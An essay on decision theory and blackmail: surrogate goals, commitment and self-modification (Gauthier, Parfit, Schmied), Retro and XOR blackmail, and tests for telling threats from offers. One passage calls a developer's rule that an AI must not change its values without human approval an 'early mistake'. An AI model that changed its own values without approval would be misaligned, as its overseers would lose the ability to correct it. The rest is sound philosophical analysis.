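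The Center on Long-Term Risk now has a research agenda on these gaps. Its unpublished work suggests that simultaneous commitment may not be essential, though the group has yet to check this. The group is more concerned about the assumption that nobody punishes an agent for being willing to renegotiate. An agent might use crude information, such as whether its opponent accepts safe improvements at all, and bargain harder against opponents that do. The 2024 program also makes its fallback offer unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation, so the group plans to make the offer conditional.

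The agenda treats participation independence as an important condition. An agent meets it by making the same demands whether or not the other side joins the arrangement. This is meant to address the worry that led the misaligned AI to opt out of Yudkowsky's procedure. The agenda also discusses a stricter condition, under which an agent must make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not join. An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the stricter one if it would have demanded only 50% without the expectation that safe improvements would soften any conflict. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary.

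Oesterheld himself has pointed out a further gap. Even if an arrangement is better for everyone than how they would originally have played, it may not be better than every other strategy they could adopt. A target who can install a surrogate goal might also be able to install a policy of refusing, and would need a reason to prefer the surrogate goal. That reason would have to come from the risks of refusal, since a surrogate goal leaves him paying as often as before.

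The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use safe improvements without any help, but that early mistakes could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, which would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis when no human can be reached. The group plans to test whether current models are ready to make commitments of this kind, study when agents would accept safe improvements, and prepare parts of the research for AI assistants.

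Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. If the agent sets its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later protect it from the consequences, it has an incentive to demand too much.

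## Whether committing in advance can do the work of a new theory

In the earlier case, a single target faces a blackmailer who follows a fixed rule of threatening only people she expects to pay. If the target can bind himself to refuse before she makes her forecast, CDT recommends that he do so, because his commitment will cause her to leave him alone. A defender of CDT can therefore say that refusing requires a means of commitment but not a new theory of choice.

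### Three ways to produce a refuser

Before the blackmailer studies him, the target in Mechanical Blackmail could change his own incentives by depositing $1,000,000 with a lawyer who will give it away if he ever pays a blackmailer. Paying would then cost him $1,001,000 and refusing $1,000,000, so he would refuse, and a blackmailer who knew about the deposit would not threaten him. If she never makes mistakes, the arrangement is worth $1,000 to him. If she wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, he still expects to lose $900, so the arrangement is worth only $100. The agent in Counterfactual Blackmail would give up to $100 million for a similar arrangement.

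Schwarz discusses a stronger form of commitment called binding, a term he borrows from the philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Someone who binds himself turns his later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can bind himself to take one box in Newcomb's problem should do so. One can accept this and still say that a threatened target should pay, because a bound target has no decision left to make.

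Philosophers also discuss resoluteness, a less drastic possibility in which the agent could still change his mind but sticks to the plan against his present preferences. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can do this. Some defend not reopening a settled question, and others defend acting on a way of deliberating that has proved beneficial. If any of them succeeds, a target who has planned to refuse doesn't need the lawyer.

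An artificial agent may be able to rewrite its own code. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. Before the copying, an agent that follows CDT will rewrite itself to cooperate, since the copy will inherit the change. After the copying, the agent will not make the same change, because the copy is now a separate machine that it cannot affect, and betrayal brings one point more whatever the copy does.

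The agent wants the same thing at both times, but it can no longer causally affect what the copy does. If a CDT agent could modify itself, it would become what is sometimes called "Son-of-CDT", an agent that always acts in the way that was best by causal reasoning at the moment of the change. Son-of-CDT does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after the change and badly in those that began before it.

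In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests keeping CDT and changing what the agent wants. If the target is so proud that he would rather bring ruin on himself and the blackmailer than give in, CDT tells him to refuse. Similarly, an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with his twin will cooperate if he cares about the twin's prison sentence as much as his own. If the aim were an agent that succeeds in a world like ours, Schwarz would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to other people. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises.

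If revenge is worth v to the target, his pride is strong enough to make him refuse only when v is greater than h − d, which is $50 million in Counterfactual Blackmail and $999,000 in Mechanical Blackmail. Pride that strong would also make him refuse in some cases where FDT recommends paying, such as Mechanical Blackmail with a blackmailer who is only 99% accurate. A designer could make him resent only the blackmailers whom it is profitable to deter, but would then have to do the policy calculation that FDT and UDT prescribe.

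### Gauthier and Parfit on useful dispositions

A target who has only resolved to refuse can still pay when the threat arrives. Long before FDT, the philosophers David Gauthier and Derek Parfit disagreed about whether acting on such a resolution is rational.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, begins with a story adapted from Hume. Two farmers would both do better harvesting together than alone. One farmer's crops ripen first, and his neighbor will help him only if she expects his help a week later. He is about to sell his farm and move to Florida, he is a poor liar, and he is indifferent to her. If at each moment he does what is best for him from then on, he won't return her help. They both know this, so he cannot sincerely assure her that he will, and he harvests alone.

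Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons for acting. He argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by how well life goes for someone who uses it, including the opportunities it gives them. An act is rational if the best way of deliberating supports it, even when another act would turn out better at the time. So the farmer should give the assurance and honour it.

Gauthier makes an exception for commitments that leave you worse off than if you had never made them. If you offered $100 for something you could have had for $50, you should still pay, provided it is worth that much to you. But if you promised to attend an unimportant meeting, forgetting that you needed the time to prepare for a crucial interview, you may stay away.

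By the same test, a blackmailer should not carry out a threat after the target refuses, because doing so leaves her c worse off than if she had never threatened him. Gauthier also holds that forming an intention is never rational if acting on it would be irrational. A blackmailer who accepts this cannot sincerely threaten anyone, unless she has a program carry out the threat, as in Mechanical Blackmail.

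Gauthier's earlier view was bolder and closer to FDT. In 1984 he argued that someone whose deterrent threat has failed should still carry it out, since the value of the policy depended on her willingness to do so. Parfit rejects this whole approach in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). His main example has two people on a desert island who cannot hide their intentions from each other. The blackmailer regularly threatens to explode a bomb to make the target her slave. To stay free, the target turns himself into someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, she threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut.

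If it is rational to act on any disposition that you had good reason to acquire, the target should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this. He later required that the target still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit then supposes that ignoring threats once saved the target's life. Under Gauthier's revised condition, the target should still refuse, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach, because the disposition has done him more good than harm.

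Gauthier could instead say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while it is beneficial to have it. The target would then hand over the coconut. But the farmer who has already been helped could also break his word, and Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to keep promises.

Parfit, like MacAskill, holds that a disposition can be rational to acquire but irrational to act on. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong post that adapts Parfit's story, applies this view to Newcomb's problem. A person who takes both boxes wishes she had been disposed to take one box when the predictor filled it, and had then surprised everybody by taking both. She does not envy the choice of a person who takes only one.

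Another of Parfit's cases is a stronger objection to Gauthier than to FDT. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe, so the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier has to call these acts rational, since they come from a disposition that benefits the man. FDT doesn't, because the robber already knows what the drug does and isn't influenced by what happens to the manuscripts. In Mechanical Blackmail, by contrast, the blackmailer forecasts the refusal itself. FDT's followers would still have to accept refusing in the coconut case if such lapses were rare enough.

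Parfit also reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan that applies to arguments from self-modification. Gauthier had argued that the ordinary theory of self-interest implies that we should adopt his theory instead. Kagan replied that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the ordinary theory is false, its advice is no evidence for anything. Likewise, if CDT recommends becoming an agent that refuses, this shows that such agents do well by CDT's standards, but not that refusing is rational. CDT is still open to the complaint that it recommends its own replacement, but Parfit sees no fault in a theory that sometimes implies that we should make ourselves irrational.

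### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein have a different reason for thinking that self-modification is not enough. Their Retro Blackmail case uses the stock-market agent again, with one change to the order of events:

1. The blackmailer obtains the agent's original source code.
2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, has an opportunity to rewrite itself so that it would refuse.
3. From the original code, she predicts what the agent will do, including whether it will rewrite itself. She releases her virus only if she is confident that it will pay.
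4. If she releases the virus, the agent either pays $100 million or loses $150 million in the crash.

When it decides whether to rewrite itself, the agent faces these losses:

| | She predicts that it will pay | She predicts that it will refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Stays as it is | $100 million | $0 |
| Rewrites itself to refuse | $150 million | $0 |

A CDT agent treats her prediction as something it cannot influence, because she works from the original code and nothing the agent does now can alter what that code was. The change makes no difference if she predicts that the agent will refuse, and it costs an extra $50 million if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent therefore does not make the change, she foresees this, and the agent loses $100 million.

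The agent would even pay to avoid the change. If it is certain that the blackmailer will predict payment, it expects to save $50 million by staying as it is, so it would pay any smaller sum to prevent the rewriting. Soares and Fallenstein give the figure as $49 million. If the agent thought she would predict payment only with probability s, it would pay up to s × $50 million. An agent that spends $49 million to avoid the change and then pays the blackmailer loses $149 million, whereas an agent that rewrote itself would have lost nothing. If the blackmailer were going to read its code after the change, the same agent would have paid up to $100 million to make that change.

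The opposing argument is that the agent and the blackmailer's model of it start from the same code and face the same decision about whether to rewrite themselves, so they will reach the same conclusion. If the agent rewrites itself to refuse, the model will too, and the blackmailer, expecting refusal, does not release her virus. Otherwise she goes ahead with the threat, so the agent should rewrite itself. This argument relies on the idea, common to UDT and FDT, that an agent decides for every instance of its algorithm. Using CDT to choose a policy doesn't help, because the policy cannot affect a forecast made from the original code.

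EDT also favours the agent rewriting itself. When the agent makes that choice, it has not yet learned whether a threat is coming, so rewriting itself would be excellent news about what the blackmailer will predict, just as taking one box is good news in the original Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent that had not rewritten itself would pay once the threat arrived. Retro Blackmail is therefore evidence against relying on CDT to repair itself, but someone could accept that without accepting FDT.

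### How much depends on the early forecast

If the blackmailer read the agent's current code, or could see whether it had rewritten itself, then rewriting itself would help cause her prediction, and CDT would recommend it. Retro Blackmail requires a blackmailer who knows how the agent started out, does not see its current state, and still correctly predicts whether it changed. Her predictions need not be perfect, though, because the break-even error rate is the same as in Counterfactual Blackmail.

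Soares and Fallenstein argue that CDT would decline to protect the agent by changing it even before she stole the code, if the agent expected her to work from its *original* code. Any change the agent makes, however early, comes after that code was written.

As in Counterfactual Blackmail, programmers who foresee the threat can avoid it by building an agent that refuses. They could also give the agent Schwarz's vengeful streak from the start, so that the blackmailer would read the code of a CDT agent that prefers to refuse. But an agent without that streak would decline to acquire it later, for the same reason that it declines to rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein address their conclusion to programmers who hope the machine will solve the problem itself. An intelligent system will repair many defects in its own reasoning, but an agent that starts with CDT will not regard its vulnerability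 to this blackmail as a defect.

A defender of CDT might use Neal's argument that the agent could be the blackmailer's simulation. With these figures, CDT would then recommend the change, just as it recommended refusing in Counterfactual Blackmail. But the argument gives the agent no reason to change if the blackmailer analyses its code without running it.

Retro Blackmail is much less of a problem for a human target. A blackmailer might know about the target's childhood and education, but she has no copy of his original decision procedure. She would probably base her early forecast on facts about people like him, so it would be the same whether or not he later committed to refusing.

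### FDT as a theory of commitment

In July 2026, Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposed separating decision theory, which would study which choices are rational, from commitment theory, which would study how we should force our future selves to be irrational. On this view, FDT and CDT do not compete. Schmied invites readers to make a single "great commitment" to do from now on whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. A person who has made it refuses blackmail out of loyalty to his past self. He need not believe that refusing is rational or that his choice affects the past.

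Schmied says this commitment gives the same practical recommendations as FDT. It also covers threats nobody thought of in advance, whereas a deposit with a lawyer protects the target only in the situations written into the agreement. Schmied thinks people can make such a commitment, and compares it to telling yourself in the evening to get up early. Schmied leaves whether anyone could keep it in a case like Bomb as an empirical question.

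Retro Blackmail is an exception to the claim that the recommendations are the same. An agent that makes the commitment because CDT recommends it becomes Son-of-CDT, which gives in when the forecast comes from its original code. Schmied answers that humans, and probably almost all other agents, don't face this problem. To exploit it, someone would have had to predict their earlier selves accurately enough to tell whether they would make the great commitment or adopt FDT, which are very similar. This answer is convincing for humans, but less so for an artificial agent whose developers have kept its original code.

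The two theories also differ over someone who receives a blackmail letter before he has heard of the great commitment. Under FDT, he should refuse to pay if the blackmailer predicts accurately enough. On Schmied's account, he has no commitment to honour, so he should pay if paying is rational under ordinary decision theory.

In a reply on LessWrong, Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational". Dai thought it more important to settle what rationality is than to make FDT's recommendations palatable. Dai also did not want to concede that we should make our future selves irrational while a simpler account remained possible, namely that we should always do what is rational. Schmied answered that rationality might have two parts, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai was willing to consider this but worried that a compromise made to persuade people would cause more confusion in the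 long run.

Schmied does not regard the proposal as the final truth either, and thinks that fully justifying FDT's recommendations requires claims about which possible situations are real. Schmied intends the proposal to let people agree on the smaller point about commitment before they argue about metaphysics, but had not yet tried it in conversation when Dai asked whether it had worked.

Another commenter rewrote the ending of Schmied's version of Bomb. In the new ending, the agent sees the bomb and wonders how firm his commitment was. He reasons that the predictor, who knows him better than he knows himself, may have foreseen that he would falter, and he takes the other box. A target threatened by a very reliable blackmailer has the same reason to doubt his own resolve.

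## XOR blackmail: whether it is rational to pay for good news

An agent that follows EDT protects itself in Retro Blackmail, but one that follows CDT does not. Soares and Fallenstein also devised a case that favours CDT. In this case, EDT recommends paying someone who has neither caused nor threatened any harm, while CDT and FDT recommend refusing.

The case first appeared in Fallenstein's *Exploiting EDT* (2014). Fallenstein wanted a better objection to EDT than the old example of a lesion that causes both smoking and illness. In that example, smoking is evidence of the lesion only if the agent is unsure how much he wants to smoke, and an artificial agent would know its own goals.

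### Two versions of the message

In Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 version, Evidential Blackmail, an artificial agent has invested in a company whose chief executive is facing rumours. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. An honest AI researcher finds out whether there is a scandal. As in Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher can predict the agent perfectly from its source code.

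She could sell the agent what she knows, but it would not pay much. Even if a warning let it avoid the whole loss, the warning would be worth only 0.4% of $150 million, or $600,000, in advance. So she drafts a message asking for $100 million, and sends it in either of two situations:

- There is no scandal, and she predicts that the agent will pay when it reads the message.
- There is a scandal, and she predicts that the agent will refuse.

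The message explains this procedure but does not reveal which situation the agent is in.

Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with termites and call it XOR Blackmail. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true. A homeowner has heard a rumour that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. An honest predictor learns whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking him for $1,000. She sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: he will pay and has no termites, or he will not pay and has them.

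There are four combinations of letter and termites, and each policy leaves two of them possible:

| | House has no termites | House has termites |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | letter, −$1,000 | no letter, −$1,000,000 |
| Policy of refusing | no letter, $0 | letter, −$1,000,000 |

Let p be the probability of termites. A payer loses p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 on average, and a refuser loses p × $1,000,000. Payers have termites just as often as refusers and lose an extra (1 − p) × $1,000. With the 2015 figures, the agent expects to lose:

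- if it pays: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- if it refuses: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

### Why EDT recommends paying

A follower of EDT who has received the letter takes its arrival as given. Because the letter is true, paying would mean that he has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing would mean that he has them and loses $1,000,000, so he pays. A predictor who knows this can write to every follower of EDT whose house has no termites and collect $1,000 from each.

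In the exchange that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published, a correspondent agreed with Soares that refusing is the best policy before the letter arrives, but argued that paying seems best for someone who already has it. Soares replied that a homeowner holding the letter should still not think "if I pay, I will have no termites", because paying cannot affect whether the house has termites.

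That sentence is true as a prediction, though, because a homeowner who knows that the letter is honest and that he will pay can be certain that his house is sound. EDT evaluates acts using such predictions, whereas CDT and FDT evaluate them by what would be different if he paid.

A defender of EDT can also appeal to results. Suppose 1,000 people would pay and 1,000 would refuse, and that 10% of each group have termites:

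| | People who get letters | Average loss among them | Average loss in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 900 | $1,000 | $100,900 |
| Refusers | 100 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

Among people who get letters, payers do far better. The same comparison favoured paying in Schwarz's case of the $1 demand, where it supported CDT, but here it counts against CDT, so a causal decision theorist cannot rely on it in general. A causal decision theorist does better to compare people whose houses are in the same condition. Among those with termites, payers and refusers lose the same amount. Among those without termites, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose nothing.

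### Why CDT and FDT recommend refusing

A follower of CDT reasons that the house either had termites or didn't before he opened the letter. Paying now wouldn't change the probability that it has them, so he would only lose $1,000.

A follower of FDT supposes first that his decision procedure returns "pay", then "refuse". The predictor's forecast differs between the two cases, and so does the condition under which she writes to him. The chance of termites stays the same, because termites do not depend on anyone's reasoning. He therefore compares the two rows of the first table and refuses, because refusing saves him an expected (1 − p) × $1,000.

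Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by asking a refuser with termites what would have happened if he had paid. A follower of CDT answers that the letter would still have come, the house would still have had termites, and he would have been $1,000 poorer. As before, this answer requires him to imagine a perfect predictor getting it wrong. A follower of FDT answers that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not written. CDT's answer does no harm here, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the same way of imagining alternatives leads CDT to the wrong choice in Newcomb's problem.

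### Whether self-knowledge helps

The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT in the smoking example by pointing out that an agent can notice his own urge to smoke. Once he has noticed it, smoking tells him nothing more about the lesion, so EDT lets him smoke. This argument is called the tickle defence. Another proposal, ratification, requires an agent to choose an act that still looks best assuming he will choose it.

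Yudkowsky and Soares argue that neither helps the homeowner. Suppose he knows that he will pay, and so knows that his house is sound. When he considers refusing, he must still assume that an infallible predictor foresaw the refusal and wrote to him because he has termites, so paying still looks better. EDT stops recommending payment only if he gives paying a probability of exactly zero, because he then cannot calculate probabilities conditional on paying. They object that this would require someone else to work out the right act and convince him in advance that he will choose it.

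In the comments under *Exploiting EDT*, Abram Demski considered the tickle defence. An agent that knows it is the type to pay might conclude that the researcher has already predicted payment. Refusing would then not change the chance of a scandal, so the agent would refuse. Demski found this implausible because an agent that imagines refusing will probably also imagine that the researcher predicted the refusal.

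I think whether the tickle defence works here depends on what the predictor can foresee. Suppose she can read the target's decision procedure but cannot foresee a last-minute lapse. A target who knows that his procedure returns "pay" can then regard refusing as a lapse that she would have missed, so under EDT he should keep his $1,000. If she can foresee lapses too, refusing is still bad news. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that she is infallible, so refusing is bad news in their version. They call substituting a fallible predictor a trivial exercise, but it is less trivial than that, because the tickle defence may succeed against some fallible predictors.

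Soares says the problem still works if she is 99% accurate, and probably if she is 51% accurate, provided termites cost enough more than the payment. Suppose her forecasts are equally accurate for payers and refusers, and the homeowner initially puts the chance of termites at 10%. At 51% accuracy, after receiving the letter, he has a 9.6% chance of termites if he pays and a 10.4% chance if he refuses. The difference is worth about $7,200, so EDT still recommends paying $1,000.

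The 2015 version is much more sensitive to error. If the researcher is 99% accurate, the chance of a scandal given a refusal is only 28% and the expected loss is about $43 million, so EDT recommends refusing to pay $100 million. A scandal is so unlikely to begin with that EDT recommends paying only if the researcher's accuracy is at least about 99.8%.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that EDT errs because it cannot set aside a correlation between an act and the rest of the world. They illustrate this with a choice between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make the agent do the opposite of what he would otherwise do, in which case he will need a hospital check costing $1,000. If he believes that he almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had hit him, so he takes the $1 and his belief proves correct. A follower of CDT or FDT would take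 the $100 and prove the belief false. Soares concludes that one can control a follower of EDT by telling him suitable facts about himself.

### Managing the news

In 1981 David Lewis, with Newcomb's problem in mind, criticized EDT for "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the criticism but think that Newcomb's problem doesn't support it. FDT also recommends taking one box there, because of what the decision procedure influences, regardless of any news the choice might bring.

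They think XOR Blackmail does support the accusation, but they prefer a case of their own that needs no unusual predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads they will release their prisoner, John, and if it lands tails they will torture him. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds:

1. A light flashes. It matches the coin 90% of the time, with green for heads and red for tails.
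2. If John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash is red.
3. The kidnappers erase his memory of the round.

John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He has just seen a red light and does not know which round he is in.

If the agent doesn't pay the dollar, he thinks there is a 90% chance that he will be tortured. If he pays, the light he has just seen may come from a device that he rigged in the first round, which would make it worthless as evidence, so the chance of torture looks lower. In one fully worked version, it is about 86.7%, so EDT recommends paying. CDT and FDT recommend keeping the dollar, because paying doesn't affect the coin.

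The full version adds a second coin, which makes one of the two flashes bright and the other dim. This avoids a dispute about how people should update when they might have the same experience twice. On one view, called the Relevance Limiting Thesis, John learns only that he sees red at least once. Without the second coin, his chance of torture would then be the same whether he pays or not, so EDT would not recommend paying. Because the flashes differ in the full version, no experience can repeat and the thesis makes no difference. Isaacs and Levinstein add that most philosophers reject it anyway.

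Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the argument from results, which favours EDT in Newcomb's problem, counts against it here. Kidnappers torture payers exactly as often as non-payers, and payers also lose money. Paying only makes red lights more common, and so makes each one less alarming. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that warns you of migraines to send you some false warnings too.

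The tickle defence does not help in John's case, because what matters is whether he actually pays. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that ratification would plausibly change EDT's recommendation, but they distrust it because it sometimes rules out every available act. They also acknowledge that Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, defines ostrich-like behaviour more narrowly. On his definition, a theory counts as ostrich-like only if it recommends changing one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, which EDT does not do.

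Conitzer describes a related weakness in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017). A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In this one, a woman wakes in a white room and is offered a bet. She thinks it two-thirds likely that she also faces the same bet in a black room on another day. If she does, accepting both times gains her 18. If she doesn't, accepting loses her 24. Since accepting now is strong evidence that she accepts in the black room too, EDT values the bet at ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4. She therefore accepts, and this bet combined with another guarantees a loss. A follower of CDT ignores the black room when deciding in the white one, and so avoids the guaranteed loss.

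### How a follower of EDT might refuse

EDT recommends paying only once the message has arrived. Demski pointed out under *Exploiting EDT* that an agent that knew about the researcher in advance would block her calls and send her emails to the spam folder. With the 2015 figures, it would spend up to $99.6 million on this, because it expects to lose that much more if it is a payer.

Demski still calls this an odd way to manage the news. But Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which a follower of EDT pays $1 to avoid learning what is in the opaque box, and they treat it more leniently than John's case. That agent is protecting himself from a later choice that he expects to make badly. An agent that blocks the researcher does so for the same reason. Fallenstein compares this agent to a follower of CDT who, before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, would buy a potion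 that leaves him unable to lift two boxes.

A more thorough solution is to apply EDT to policies. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) distinguishes two ways of extending EDT to a series of decisions, in which the agent treats either only its next act or its whole future policy as evidence. Neither stops the homeowner from paying, because he has only one decision left once he has the letter, and the two methods give the same answer for a single decision.

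To refuse, a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) would have to rank policies by how good the news of each would be before any letter came, and keep to the best one. Learning in advance that he is someone who refuses gives him no evidence about termites and saves him an expected (1 − p) × $1,000, where p is the probability of termites, so he refuses under this version of EDT. But this version no longer takes into account everything he knows, which many people would see as the point of EDT. It could also still lead him to choose a policy just because it is good news. If people who refuse such letters tended to own older houses with more termites, being a refuser would be bad news even in advance.

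Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, suggests that EDT may get a similar result without being changed, because a target who might be the predictor's simulation has to reason from a more impartial position. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* makes the same argument about that problem. In one version it puts the chance of being a simulation at two-thirds and concludes that both EDT and CDT would recommend taking one box.

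For XOR Blackmail, the result depends on the stakes. Suppose that the predictor always simulates the homeowner reading the letter once, that he cares only about the real homeowner's losses, and that 10% of houses have termites. If he is a payer, two people read the letter when the house is sound (the real homeowner and the simulation), but only the simulation reads it when there are termites. For a refuser it is the other way round. The chance of termites, given that he is reading the letter, is then:

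- if he pays: 0.1 / (0.1 + 2 × 0.9) = 5.3%
- if he refuses: (2 × 0.1) / (2 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 18.2%

Paying is still good news, worth about $129,000, so EDT recommends it. With the 2015 figures, the good news is worth less than $1 million by the same calculation, so EDT recommends refusing to pay $100 million. On the Relevance Limiting Thesis, EDT recommends refusing in both cases, because someone reads the letter whatever happens, so its arrival is no evidence.

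A commenter under *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail problem* defends EDT differently, arguing that blackmail is a kind of attack and that an attacker could single out the followers of any theory, so losing to one does not show that EDT is worse than its rivals. But the case passes Yudkowsky and Soares's test of fairness. The predictor responds only to whether people would pay, so a follower of CDT who decided to pay would lose the same $1,000. The commenter's argument is stronger as a warning against judging EDT by this case alone. How much EDT's followers lose in practice depends on how many people send letters like this one, just as the losses of CDT's followers depend on how many blackmailers can predict their targets.

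### Whether the case is blackmail at all

In a LessWrong entry on the case, Yudkowsky objects to the name because people don't normally use "blackmail" to mean this. In his wording of the letter, the predictor says that she did not put the termites there. She will not add any if the homeowner refuses or remove any if he pays. In Mechanical Blackmail, by contrast, paying stops a program that would otherwise ruin the target, which is why CDT recommends paying in that case and refusing in XOR blackmail.

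Refusers may even benefit from the predictor's letters. She gains no money by writing to them, though she might do so to keep her reputation for honesty among people who pay. Since a refuser hears from her only if he has termites, Yudkowsky describes the letter as a valuable free warning. A payer who knows that she is checking his house can learn just as much, because no letter means he has termites, but he pays $1,000 whenever the news is good.

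## How to tell a threat from an offer

A target who refuses every proposal of the form "pay, or you will be worse off" will turn down many good trades. For example, a baker who keeps her bread unless she gets $3 also leaves the customer worse off for refusing. XOR Blackmail is easy to distinguish from a threat because the predictor threatens nothing, but for most other proposals, a target who refuses threats needs a way to recognise them.

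Vladimir Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* (2010) starts from the natural answer, which is to compare the proposal with a default where the other agent does nothing. In blackmail, both of the target's options leave him worse off than the default, and one leaves the blackmailer better off. In ordinary bargaining, the default is worse for the target than what is offered.

By the time the target has to choose, the default is no longer available. The target in Mechanical Blackmail can lose $1,000 or $1,000,000. A warehouse owner faces the same two losses if his roof is about to collapse on his stock and a roofer offers to repair it for $1,000, but only the blackmail target is being threatened. Nesov writes that if we ignore the default, abstaining from harm looks just like doing good, "a charitable gift of not blowing up your car".

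Nesov also asked why this unavailable situation should matter more than any other, such as one where the Flying Spaghetti Monster hands you $1,000. A commenter replied that a commitment to refuse could have kept the blackmailer away, but no commitment could have brought the Monster into existence. Nesov asked what in the problem justifies that distinction. This is FDT's difficulty with counterpossibles, since the blackmailer's decision may follow logically from facts about her and the target.

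Nesov suspects that a situation feels like blackmail when your mind has already concluded, by some process you cannot inspect, that you should not cooperate. If so, "blackmail" does not name a feature of the decision problem, and "Don't respond to blackmail" would be poor advice, because the hard part is deciding what to call blackmail.

### Four tests

Commenters on Nesov's post suggest several ways to set the default, and some cases to test them on. The cases include a threat to expose a secret, a sale of food, a bystander who wants $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond, and a firefighters' strike.

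The simplest test is whether the proposal leaves the target worse off than if the other agent did nothing. This gives the expected answers for the secret and the food. But a bystander who does nothing lets the child drown, so her demand counts as an offer, though many people would call it extortion. The strikers' demand also counts as an offer, since they are doing nothing until the city pays them more. One commenter defended doing nothing as the default because anything else takes effort from the other agent. Another replied that someone who enjoys blowing up cars, and wants $10,000 to leave yours alone, is still blackmailing you.

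A moral test compares the proposal with what the proposer owes the target. The bystander ought to save the child for nothing, so her demand is extortion. Selling food is fine unless the customers are so poor that the seller ought to give it to them. The commenter who proposed this test added that a wife who charges her husband for staying faithful to him is extorting him, unless she would otherwise have divorced him, which she is entitled to do.

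The strike is harder to classify because the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering people, and they disagree about who owes what. Even the threat to expose a secret is hard to classify. *Blackmail as a Victimless Crime* (1998) points out that it is legal to gossip about someone's embarrassing secret and to ask for money. If the blackmailer does not owe the target her silence, exposing him does not deprive him of anything she owes him.

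The next test compares the proposal with what the other agent would have done if it hadn't expected to influence the target. A blackmailer who would lose by publishing a secret would have kept quiet, so she is making a threat. A grocer would have kept the food, so he is making an offer. The bystander is threatening to withhold a rescue if she would have jumped in anyway, and selling one if she doesn't care about children. The firefighters are making a threat if they would otherwise be at work, and an offer if they would have left for better jobs.

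This test fits the argument for refusing, which depends on the other side treating refusers better. But the blackmailer can get around it by changing her own preferences. If she learns to enjoy exposing people, she would expose even someone she could not influence, and her demand becomes an offer to restrain herself. The commenter who raised this problem suggested applying the test to the blackmailer as she was before the change, since she would not have acquired the taste if she had not expected people to respond to it. The target then has to know how his blackmailer came to be as she is, which is also true of the countess's policy of paying only blackmailers who had not been made that way on purpose.

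Someone who has always been cruel still counts as making an offer. That sounds like a misuse of the word, but the classification may still be right for deciding what to do. If she would expose refusers as readily as payers, then under the break-even rule the target should also pay.

The last test is whether the target would like to receive more such proposals. People want traders to choose them and blackmailers to choose someone else. Another commenter attributed this to incentives, since paying blackmailers encourages them to dig up dirt, while buying from traders encourages them to stock what you want. This test still depends on the default, as the drowning child case shows. A bystander who charges $1,000 to save the child is welcome if nobody else would be there, but unwelcome if she takes the place of someone who would have helped for free.

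| | Exposing a secret | Selling food | $1,000 to save a child | Firefighters' strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than inaction? | threat | offer | offer | offer |
| Worse than what is owed? | depends on whether silence is owed | offer, unless the food is owed | threat | disputed |
| Worse than what the other would do without influence? | threat, unless she enjoys exposing people | offer | depends on the bystander | depends on whether they would otherwise work |
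| Unwelcome if more common? | threat | offer | depends on who else would be there | depends on who else would do the job |

Criminal law shows that recognising a threat does not settle how to respond. A commenter noted that being locked in a prison built by the state is nobody's default outcome, yet ignoring the law seems a bad idea. A thief who wants fewer threats of prison gains nothing from a policy of defiance, because courts do not spare people for being known to defy them.

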